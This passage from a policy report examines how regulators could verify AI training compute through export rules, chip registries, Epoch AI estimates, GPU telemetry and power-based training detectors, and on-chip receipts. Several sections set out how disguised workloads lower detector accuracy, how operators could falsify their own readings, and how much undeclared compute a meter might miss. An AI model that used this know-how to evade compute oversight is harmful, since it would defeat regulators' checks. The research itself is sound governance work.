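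BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS now says that restrictions from 2023 already covered chips abroad if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Before the rule came out, BIS had also supported a bill to give it clear authority over remote access.

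That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let BIS require licences for remote access and penalise companies that break the rules. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by November 17. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress begins on January 3. The same article says Nvidia had told customers it wouldn't sell to firms that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A firm with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the number in the new rule, and still met Nvidia's condition.

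### Energy reports

The European Union already collects yearly reports from data centres, but its aim is to reduce their energy use. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy and water consumption, waste heat and use of renewable energy. About 49 servers with eight H100s each would reach that threshold. The scheme therefore covers any site that could plausibly train a frontier model, along with many that serve websites, banks and hospitals.

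A US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would set a much higher threshold. It would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from AI facilities, or connected groups of them, above 50 megawatts. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in the House on June 8, 2026, with Nanette Barragán as co-leader. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) says the Democrats' victory in November has improved the bill's prospects. A 2024 Senate bill would have made reporting voluntary. The new bill includes penalties based on the facility's size and how late the report is, but doesn't specify amounts.

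A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a site of about 50 megawatts. In the earlier example, servers for 32,500 H100s drew about 41 megawatts, and networking, storage and cooling could take the site past 50. But it would be hard to learn much about the run from the site's annual energy total. Over 90 days, the servers would use about 89 gigawatt-hours, a fifth of the 438 that a 50-megawatt site uses in a year at full power. The total would be the same whether the rest went to more training or to answering users' questions.

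Energy figures are more useful alongside a count of chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Vanguard USA is a minor outlet, and the details are unclear. If a site had imported 32,500 H100s but drew only five megawatts, officials could reasonably ask whether the chips were switched off or somewhere else.

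### Export licences and chip location

Export licences give the government some information about buyers before chips leave the seller. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, as announced in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Sellers have to confirm that no banned organisation will get access, even remotely or after the sale. The importer must also screen its own customers and users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

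A licence shows what a company may buy, which can be very different from what it has. By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. A chip registry based on licences would have counted them all. However, none had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

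The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify where advanced chips are after delivery, and chip makers would have to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The department would also study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act earlier in 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November 11 the Act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and that the Democratic leader in the House wanted to keep it there. Congress was still considering it on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of an AI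 safety advocacy group told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. The annual defence bill almost always passes, so it is probably the Act's best chance of becoming law.

Nvidia already has software for this purpose, which it described in December 2025 as optional for data-centre operators. It collects readings from the chips and can estimate their location from how long they take to reply to a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, that would rule out Shanghai but not Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since an ordinary network delay could explain it. Lau and colleagues report that in late 2026 Nvidia announced it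 would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are.

A location check is good evidence that a chip hasn't been smuggled, as long as the chip keeps replying. But a chip in the right data centre in Singapore would pass the check whether a local university or a Chinese AI company was using it, and whatever they were using it for.

### How chips have gone missing

In November 2025 the Justice Department charged a group with smuggling chips to China through countries including Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors said the group had used a Florida company as a front. If so, the sales record listed a buyer that was not the real customer, and a registry of first sales would have contained the same error.

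In 2026 the department charged three more people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited both cases as reasons to pass the Chip Security Act. When a smuggler moves chips through a third country, the record of the first delivery may be accurate, but nobody involved has any reason to file a record of the next transfer. A location check could reveal the move without that record, although neither case has shown that the checks would work against people trying to defeat them.

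Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, after reports that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was working for China, which Beijing denies.

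Nvidia would certainly have had records of its sales to a customer as large as Megaspeed. Those records could show how many chips Megaspeed bought, but investigators needed to know who was using them. The November rule now makes sellers ask who the users are, and a data centre that gives no satisfactory answer may not get its chips.

Congress may also pay whistleblowers to report chip transfers that are missing from official records. Employees of smugglers or careless resellers would know about such transfers. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that resulted from their information, and the bill then went to the House. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling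 bill clears US Senate*.

Moolenaar's committee concluded in a report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model. That finding is unusually specific because it connects particular hardware to a particular developer, but even proof that chips were diverted doesn't by itself show how many operations went into training the model.

### From a building full of chips to a training run

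Suppose a US cloud company legally sends 32,500 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia. Under the November rule, the monthly report would show who received the chips and their combined TPP, about 515 million. If Malaysia goes ahead with its plan, the data centre would also disclose the chips and the electricity they used. Nvidia's software could confirm that the chips were still there. An official with all these records would know that the site was big enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and had used enough electricity for one.

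The records would look the same if three customers had each rented a third of the chips to run chatbots. The data centre's billing records would show the difference, but the November rule does not appear to require the operator to report them.

The rule does concern training in one situation. According to Holland & Knight, a seller may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training a model for a Chinese company. The seller can ask the data centre about this, and the data centre can ask the customer, but both will have to rely on the customer's answer for most of what they learn about the model.

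## What public data reveal without a reporting duty

Researchers already use company accounts, satellite images and whatever developers publish to estimate how many AI chips exist, who owns them and how much compute went into particular models. The chip counts are fairly good, but the compute estimates for individual models are much weaker.

### Counting chips from revenue

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the AI hardware revenue in the company's quarterly accounts. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated average price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales attributes about $126 billion to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about five million at $25,000. The difference is enough for about 25 training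 runs like the earlier example with 32,500 H100s.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper comparison isn't a fair test, because Epoch AI took Huang's figure into account when it chose its price assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a software bug pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's number, so Epoch AI raised the assumed prices slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. The Blackwell estimate, about 15% below Huang's figure, is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

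The evidence is thinner for other companies' chips. Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes, so Epoch AI works them out from estimates of Google's total payments to Broadcom and its payment per chip. Amazon's Trainium2 is the clearest example of a large error. Epoch AI had inferred about 2.5 million chips from one group of Amazon data centres, but cut this to 1.4 million in March 2026 after taking Amazon's own disclosures into account. The old figure was almost 80% too high, which would fall outside a typical confidence interval. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate.

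### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Colossus 1, for example, has about 220,000 GPUs but counts as roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents because some of its chips are faster than an H100.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The number in use was lower, at about 16 million if chips take three months to go into service or about 12 million if they take six.

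Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. Its *Methodology* for ownership gives Meta as an example. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's spending just as Meta was building more for AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

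Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in breach of US export controls in 2024, but doubts that smuggling supplies the millions of chips China would need to catch up.

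Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to work out how much of the world's stock outsiders can trace. Out of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million, or 78%, to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. (Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents, so that is probably the unit.)

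Far fewer chips have a known location. Epoch AI had identified data centres housing about 15% of the total, or roughly three million chips. It had looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, so a wider search would probably find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could also trace many of the remaining owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips would still be enough for about 30 training runs like the example.

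These totals are well out of date. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate after the end of 2025, it would have reached about 41 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped two million TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A newer database described on the same page uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share is about twice as high as in the ownership data, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the customs data track where chips go, not who owns them.

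The 32,500 H100s in the example run would be about 0.16% of the 20.2 million chips, or 0.08% of 41 million. Even a perfect count of chips and owners wouldn't reveal the run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, so chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon count as Amazon's.

### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much compute each of five large US developers uses. The best evidence is for OpenAI, which has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts each year's increase into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI received the same mix of chip models as Nvidia sold that year, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

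Other developers disclose less. One of the main public clues about Anthropic's compute, which Epoch AI cited in May, was an internal memo from its competitor OpenAI that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows how many example runs would fit within each uncertainty interval, calculated by dividing the interval's width by 32,500.

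| Developer | Central estimate for December 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Width of the interval, in example runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 29 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 47 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 32 |
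| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 5 |

The estimate for SpaceXAI is much more precise than the others, probably because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI laboratories use, and outsiders have to guess how each company divides it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says its models involve "some guesswork".

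The estimates also cover all of a developer's computing, not just training. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of the company's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. It also says that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

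The amount of compute a developer uses can also change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI and gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of what SpaceXAI had been using in December.

### Estimating a closed model's training compute

Outsiders can use the same two formulas as developers, but they often have to guess the inputs. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, and the developer may also say how many tokens the model was trained on. For a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's service or a partner's, both numbers are usually secret. Outsiders then have to estimate compute from the hardware, often without knowing how many chips the developer used.

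Suppose OpenAI started a training run at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total compute at 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. If the run used 5% to 25% of that (OpenAI doesn't publish the share), lasted two to four months and ran at 20% to 60% utilisation, it would have taken between 6 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The upper figure is about 50 times the lower one, and the US states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls within the range.

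A researcher who knew how many chips the run used could estimate its compute much more precisely, as the six-fold range for Llama 3.1 405B showed. Most of the difference comes from not knowing what share of a developer's chips went to the model.

Analysts can also extrapolate from older models. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models grew four- to five-fold a year, which would mean an eight- to 11-fold increase over 18 months. That estimate may not hold for a particular model, because the trend describes the leading models as a group and the developer may have used its extra compute for reinforcement learning, a smaller model or serving customers.

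Nobody can test an outside estimate for a closed model unless its developer publishes the real figure. The Nvidia and Trainium comparisons test only chip counts. Erben and colleagues found an average gap of 1.4 between the two formulas, but only for models with disclosed inputs. An estimate based on guessed inputs would probably be much less accurate.

The evidence is weakest for the newest models. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that it had limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. A closed model released in 2026 may therefore have no public compute figure, and any figure that does exist is likely to rest on extrapolation or guesses about the hardware.

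### What developers publish about their hardware

In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the chips used for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They used software to search each model's description page, code repository and any linked research paper for signs of a particular make of chip. They accepted strong evidence as it stood and used a language model to judge the weaker cases.

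The search found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of the models. Most of the rest showed signs of Nvidia chips (1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%). The true rate of disclosure may be lower, because the software treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as strong evidence, and a developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the model. However, the search could also miss disclosures, since developers announced some of this information only in Chinese.

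Developers vary widely in what they disclose about their training chips. Google is the main user of TPUs, and most other US developers in the audit used Nvidia chips. Among well-known laboratories, only the Chinese company Zhipu AI documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, but doesn't say so in its model descriptions or technical reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have public links to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither discloses which chips it used for each model. Ríos and colleagues add that Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its database, and that the share whose developers reported it directly must be lower.

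Even full disclosure of the chip's make would supply only the peak speed for a hardware-based estimate. The make might be more useful to a regulator as a clue to who else has records. If a developer said it had trained a model on Trainium, for example, Amazon would be the obvious company to ask.

### What a legal duty would add

A reporting duty on chip makers would replace estimates with exact counts, and would have prevented an error like the one for Trainium2. Exact counts would change little for Microsoft, Google and the other large owners, because public data already show that they have more than enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The duty would be more useful for finding owners nobody has identified. A million untraced chips could in theory belong to about 100 owners with 9,800 H100s each, the minimum given earlier for reaching 10^26 FLOP in 120 days. A regulator could identify those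 owners from a registry that also covered resales.

Compute providers could report how many chips each customer had and for how long, information that is almost entirely missing from public data. Epoch AI's estimates are for the end of each year and can be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips. Billing records would remove most of that uncertainty for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. Google and Meta have the two widest intervals in the table, and a reporting duty would narrow them only if it also covered internal use.

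Requiring developers to report would add the most information about any particular model. In the OpenAI example, it would replace a 50-fold range with one number, which under the European Commission's rules should be accurate to within 30%. Public data would still be a poor check on that number. If a developer had used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and reported 8 × 10^25, both figures would be within the range outsiders could estimate.

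## Tests of measuring training compute from chips and power

Measurements from chips and power cables are better evidence of training compute than public data. During 2026 several researchers tested how much an outsider could learn from these measurements. On small machines, they can now tell quite reliably whether a chip is training a model. The best published attempt to work out how many operations the training takes was on two old chips.

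### Whether a chip is training a model

Nvidia's chips continuously produce readings of their own condition. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving into and out of the chip. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job, and they don't include the customer's code, data or model.

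The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, although the paper's breakdown of workloads by type adds up to only about 150. The chips trained a model in 867 runs and ran a finished one in 352. In the other 185, they did other work, such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video, or sat idle. The runs took about 117 chip-hours on nine types of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200, a recent data-centre chip.

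A single set of readings wouldn't be enough to tell training from inference. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, but a chip can use the same power for both and process fewer tokens when training. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, chosen as hard cases, and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio was within the range for training.

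Their classifier therefore looks for patterns over time. It divides the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features for each, such as how much the power varies, whether it rises and falls regularly, and how quickly memory use levels off. A random forest, which is a set of 400 decision trees, then classifies each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the trees' combined vote determines the classification.

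The version meant for deployment uses two forests. The first separates AI workloads from other workloads, and the second separates training from inference. The second forest uses only shape and timing, not absolute levels such as the number of watts, because otherwise it might learn how much power one chip draws with one model and fail on anything else.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows. It detected 98.9% of those that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that didn't. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads when it had not been trained on that type.

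At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a chip used all day to answer customers' questions would be mistaken for one doing training in about 88 of the day's 2,880 windows of 30 seconds each. A provider would presumably act only if most of a customer's chips looked like training for hours. That should remove many of the false alarms, but not those from an unusual workload that always resembles training.

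Because the classifier outputs a probability, a provider could also require a higher probability of training before raising an alarm. The provider could ignore small customers too, since a false alarm about someone with eight chips doesn't matter if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

To see whether the method would work on unseen chips, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. It scored 99.8% on the B200 and 100% on the other eight. These scores are higher than the overall 98.2%, probably because the training data included most of the same workloads run on other chips. Training on only one model was less reliable. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre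 chip.

A regulator could therefore build one classifier from a good mix of chips and expect it to work on the next Nvidia chip. All nine chip models tested were Nvidia's, so the study doesn't show whether it would work on other makes, such as the Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips that Anthropic also uses to train Claude.

The tests were also small. No machine had more than eight GPUs, while the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run used 32,500, about 4,000 times as many. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because their chips have to exchange so much data. This seems likely, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training spread over several chips in one machine, but they didn't test a run that used more than one machine.

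### How WAVE compares

WAVE, another 2026 project, collects much more detail but slows computation far more. It reads 24 counters through Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool that programmers use to find slow parts of their code. Rahman and Tajdari report accuracy of 87% to 93% and overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, so an hour's work would take between 13 and 54 hours. At the lower figure, a 90-day training run would take more than three years, so a provider could use WAVE only on short samples of a run.

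WAVE does a different job, so its lower accuracy doesn't make it a worse classifier. Rahman and Tajdari describe it as telling types of inference apart, but the project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a check on whether a model in use is as large, or as small, as claimed. In the project's tests, the claimed size is 25% below or above the real one.

Confirming a model's parameter count could still help a regulator estimate training compute, since the architecture-based formula needs only that and the number of training tokens. But the regulator would have to get the token count from the developer, and WAVE cannot check it.

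### Readings that the operator can't alter

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. When a customer rents chips, the provider can usually collect the readings from its own side of the system, so the customer can change what its job does but can't alter the provider's records. This protection would be weaker for a large customer that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system.

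The problem is harder when the company under investigation owns the chips, because its own software reports the readings and could report anything. Rahman and Tajdari say that a regulator would then need three additions to the hardware:

- a way to read the chip's sensors that the operator's software can't interfere with
- a cryptographic signature on every reading, so that nobody can swap in other data or reuse old readings
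- proof that the machine is running the approved monitoring program and not a modified copy

Inspectors could instead bring their own instruments. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power readings from a desktop computer's GPU with readings from an ordinary smart plug at the wall. Across 13 normal workloads, including idling, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt in the GPU's reading. A cheap external meter might therefore reveal when a chip's power readings are badly wrong, though they tested only one computer.

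Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads without using the chip's own readings. They clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured changes in the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. It was less accurate on disguised workloads, but training it on similar examples restored most of the lost accuracy.

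The operator can't alter the coil's measurements, but someone has to enter the data centre to install it. Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably also need to monitor the site continuously. Governments would need new rules to give inspectors that access.

A monitor can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from a similar coil. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in the 32,500-chip example had such a monitor and the same rate applied, inspectors would get about 3,700 false alarms an hour, so they would have to sample the chips or combine their signals. They would also need to be sure that the recordings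 it learned from contained only permitted work, because otherwise the monitor can miss training without any sign of a problem.

A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. During training, thousands of chips usually repeat the same cycle in step: a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to the parameters. The building's power demand therefore rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It detected fewer runs when the operator disguised the training, especially over short observations.

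That result would be very useful to an inspector if it held up in a real data centre, but it comes from simulated power data. At a real site, other customers, cooling equipment and batteries may make the pattern harder to detect.

### How many operations the training took

Even a perfect training detector would not show whether a model had passed a compute threshold, because that depends on the number of operations. A 2026 experiment tested whether that number could be estimated from outside the workload, using two directly linked Nvidia V100s, which are several generations older than the newest chips.

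The researcher wrote a program that imitated the training of a language model on random tokens, and ran it with 91 combinations of settings, such as the model's width and depth and the length of the texts. The researcher excluded three combinations that left the chips too idle to resemble a serious training run. The program ran ten times with each of the remaining 88, while the system recorded power draw, how often the memory was active and how much data crossed the link. Separate software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices that the program multiplied.

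The first estimator worked from energy:

Operations = (energy used above idle − energy for memory traffic − energy for link traffic − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the 88 configurations by finding the energy requirements that best fitted the known totals. The estimator then predicted the number of operations for the remaining third. The median error across 200 random splits was 15.1%.

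Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, even though the extra readings should help to subtract the energy used to move data. Every configuration kept both chips busy with 16-bit arithmetic, so total energy probably already followed the number of operations closely. The memory reading was also crude, because it measured how often the memory was active but not how much data moved. The estimator therefore assumed that data moved at full speed whenever the memory was active. Dropping only the link traffic left the error at 15.1%, which suggests that the memory term caused the extra error.

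A small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%. It used all three readings, the length of the run and several ratios between them, and unlike the first estimator, it could learn nonlinear relationships. The strongest attempt to disguise the workloads raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low.

The median error of 10.4% would be well within the European Commission's 30% margin, but half of the estimates had larger errors. A 41% undercount would put a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at about 8.9 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

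The experiment is also far smaller and simpler than a frontier training run. At 40% utilisation, two V100s would need roughly 32,000 years to carry out 10^26 operations. A frontier developer may use several number formats, thousands of servers and more than one type of chip, and some of the hardware will fail during the run. Using more chips wouldn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. If a job uses 20% less energy per operation than the calibration assumed, it does so on all 32,500 chips, so the errors don't cancel out.

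Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* why energy per operation is the weak point in estimating compute from power. A meter measures total energy, which is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one takes, plus overhead. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the meter doesn't measure any of these. The same energy reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

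They measured this range on Nvidia A100s and calculated how much undeclared work a power meter might miss. In the worst case, the missed work equaled 116% of the operations the machine could have carried out in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips work faster in some formats than in others. With the tightest extra conditions, including letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

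The two studies are compatible. The V100 estimator did well because it was calibrated on the same kind of ordinary 16-bit training that it later measured. An inspector who knows little about the workload has no such calibration, and so learns much less from the meter's readings.

### Chips that issue receipts

Some researchers propose having the chip count its own operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them too easily for a regulator to trust them. A stronger design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would put a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor all instructions and data going in and out and produce signed records of the work.

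Such records could serve as receipts. In a simple version, the system would work like this:

1. The chip loads its inputs, such as a half-trained model, together with the receipts for the work that produced them.
2. The second processor counts the operations that the chip performs.
3. When the result leaves the chip, the processor attaches a new signed receipt. It gives the number of operations, a unique serial number, a short code that matches only this result, and the serial numbers of the earlier receipts.
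4. A regulator starts with the finished model, follows the receipts back and adds up the operations.

The serial numbers on the receipts prevent double counting. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then makes two copies and fine-tunes one for programming and the other for medicine, using 10^25 FLOP each. It then merges the two, which takes almost no compute. Each copy has a history of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and both histories include the same receipts for the base model. Adding the histories would count those receipts twice and give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the merged model above a threshold of 10^26. If the regulator uses the serial numbers to count each receipt only once, the total is 7 × 10^25.

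The total would automatically exclude failed experiments, because nothing they produced went into the model. It would combine work by different providers, even when a run was split between them. A developer that bought synthetic text from another company could get a receipt with it instead of guessing how many operations produced the text.

Receipts would make every version of the total easy to calculate, but the regulator would still have to decide how far back to follow them. For the distilled model discussed earlier, that choice changed the total by a factor of more than seven. Receipts would also include some operations that the European Commission lets developers leave out, such as repeating calculations to save memory, unless the receipts listed those separately.

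The chain would break wherever an input had no receipt. This would happen often at first, since the millions of AI chips already in use can't issue receipts. The regulator would know from a missing receipt that some work was unaccounted for, but not how much.

### What a provider could use now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. (These are different from the 20 inference measures in *Beyond Training*.) The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to reporting training compute.

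| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, training detection when the operator cooperates, rough power monitoring, physical inspections |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software, training detection that withstands disguise |
| Needs research | On-chip operation counting, signed records of training, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
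| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

The ratings date from April 2026, and some of the evidence has improved since then. The paper says that nobody had systematically tested training detection against disguised workloads, but Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later. It also says that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and his co-authors have since provided one, though only for simulated data.

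A cloud provider could already use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on its Nvidia chips. If a customer with 32,500 H100s said it was only running chatbots, the provider could check that claim against the readings. This would make it more practical for providers to act as verifiers, as *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes. The provider should treat a mismatch only as a reason to question the customer, because the classifier's accuracy on large clusters is unknown.

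The provider could also try to estimate operations from power, after calibrating the method on its own training jobs. This could be much more precise than an estimate from the invoice alone, which is uncertain by a factor of about three because utilisation is unknown. If the error at full scale were about 10%, a true total of 10^26 would produce an estimate between roughly 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26. A regulator could then use the estimate to catch a developer that reported half the real figure, but not to settle a dispute about a model close to the threshold. A provider would need to test the method on hundreds or thousands of modern chips before a regulator could rely on it even to catch underreporting that large.

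A government would find it harder to check a developer that trains on its own chips, as Google does. As long as it trusted the company, it could use the company's readings as a routine check. Otherwise, inspectors would have to bring their own coils or meters, and ideally they would also rerun some of the declared work.

Receipts would let inspectors rely on the chips instead, but nobody has built a working prototype. One design for on-chip metering would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space on the chip seems to be a smaller problem than time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even if the firms had begun in April 2026, receipts wouldn't cover most large training runs until between late 2031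 and 2034.

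## Checking reports against one another

A regulator with reports from chip makers, compute providers and developers can check whether they are consistent. This can expose a developer's figure that is badly wrong, but it can rarely prove that a figure is right, because many different training runs would fit the same records.

### Declared and undeclared runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared runs match their descriptions, and that there are no large undeclared runs. The working paper is about agreements between states, but a national regulator would have the same tasks.

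| Task | Part | What an inspector would confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Declared runs | Model histories | The developer produced the model with the data, code and compute it described |
| Declared runs | Evaluations | The model has the properties the rules require, such as acceptable results in safety tests |
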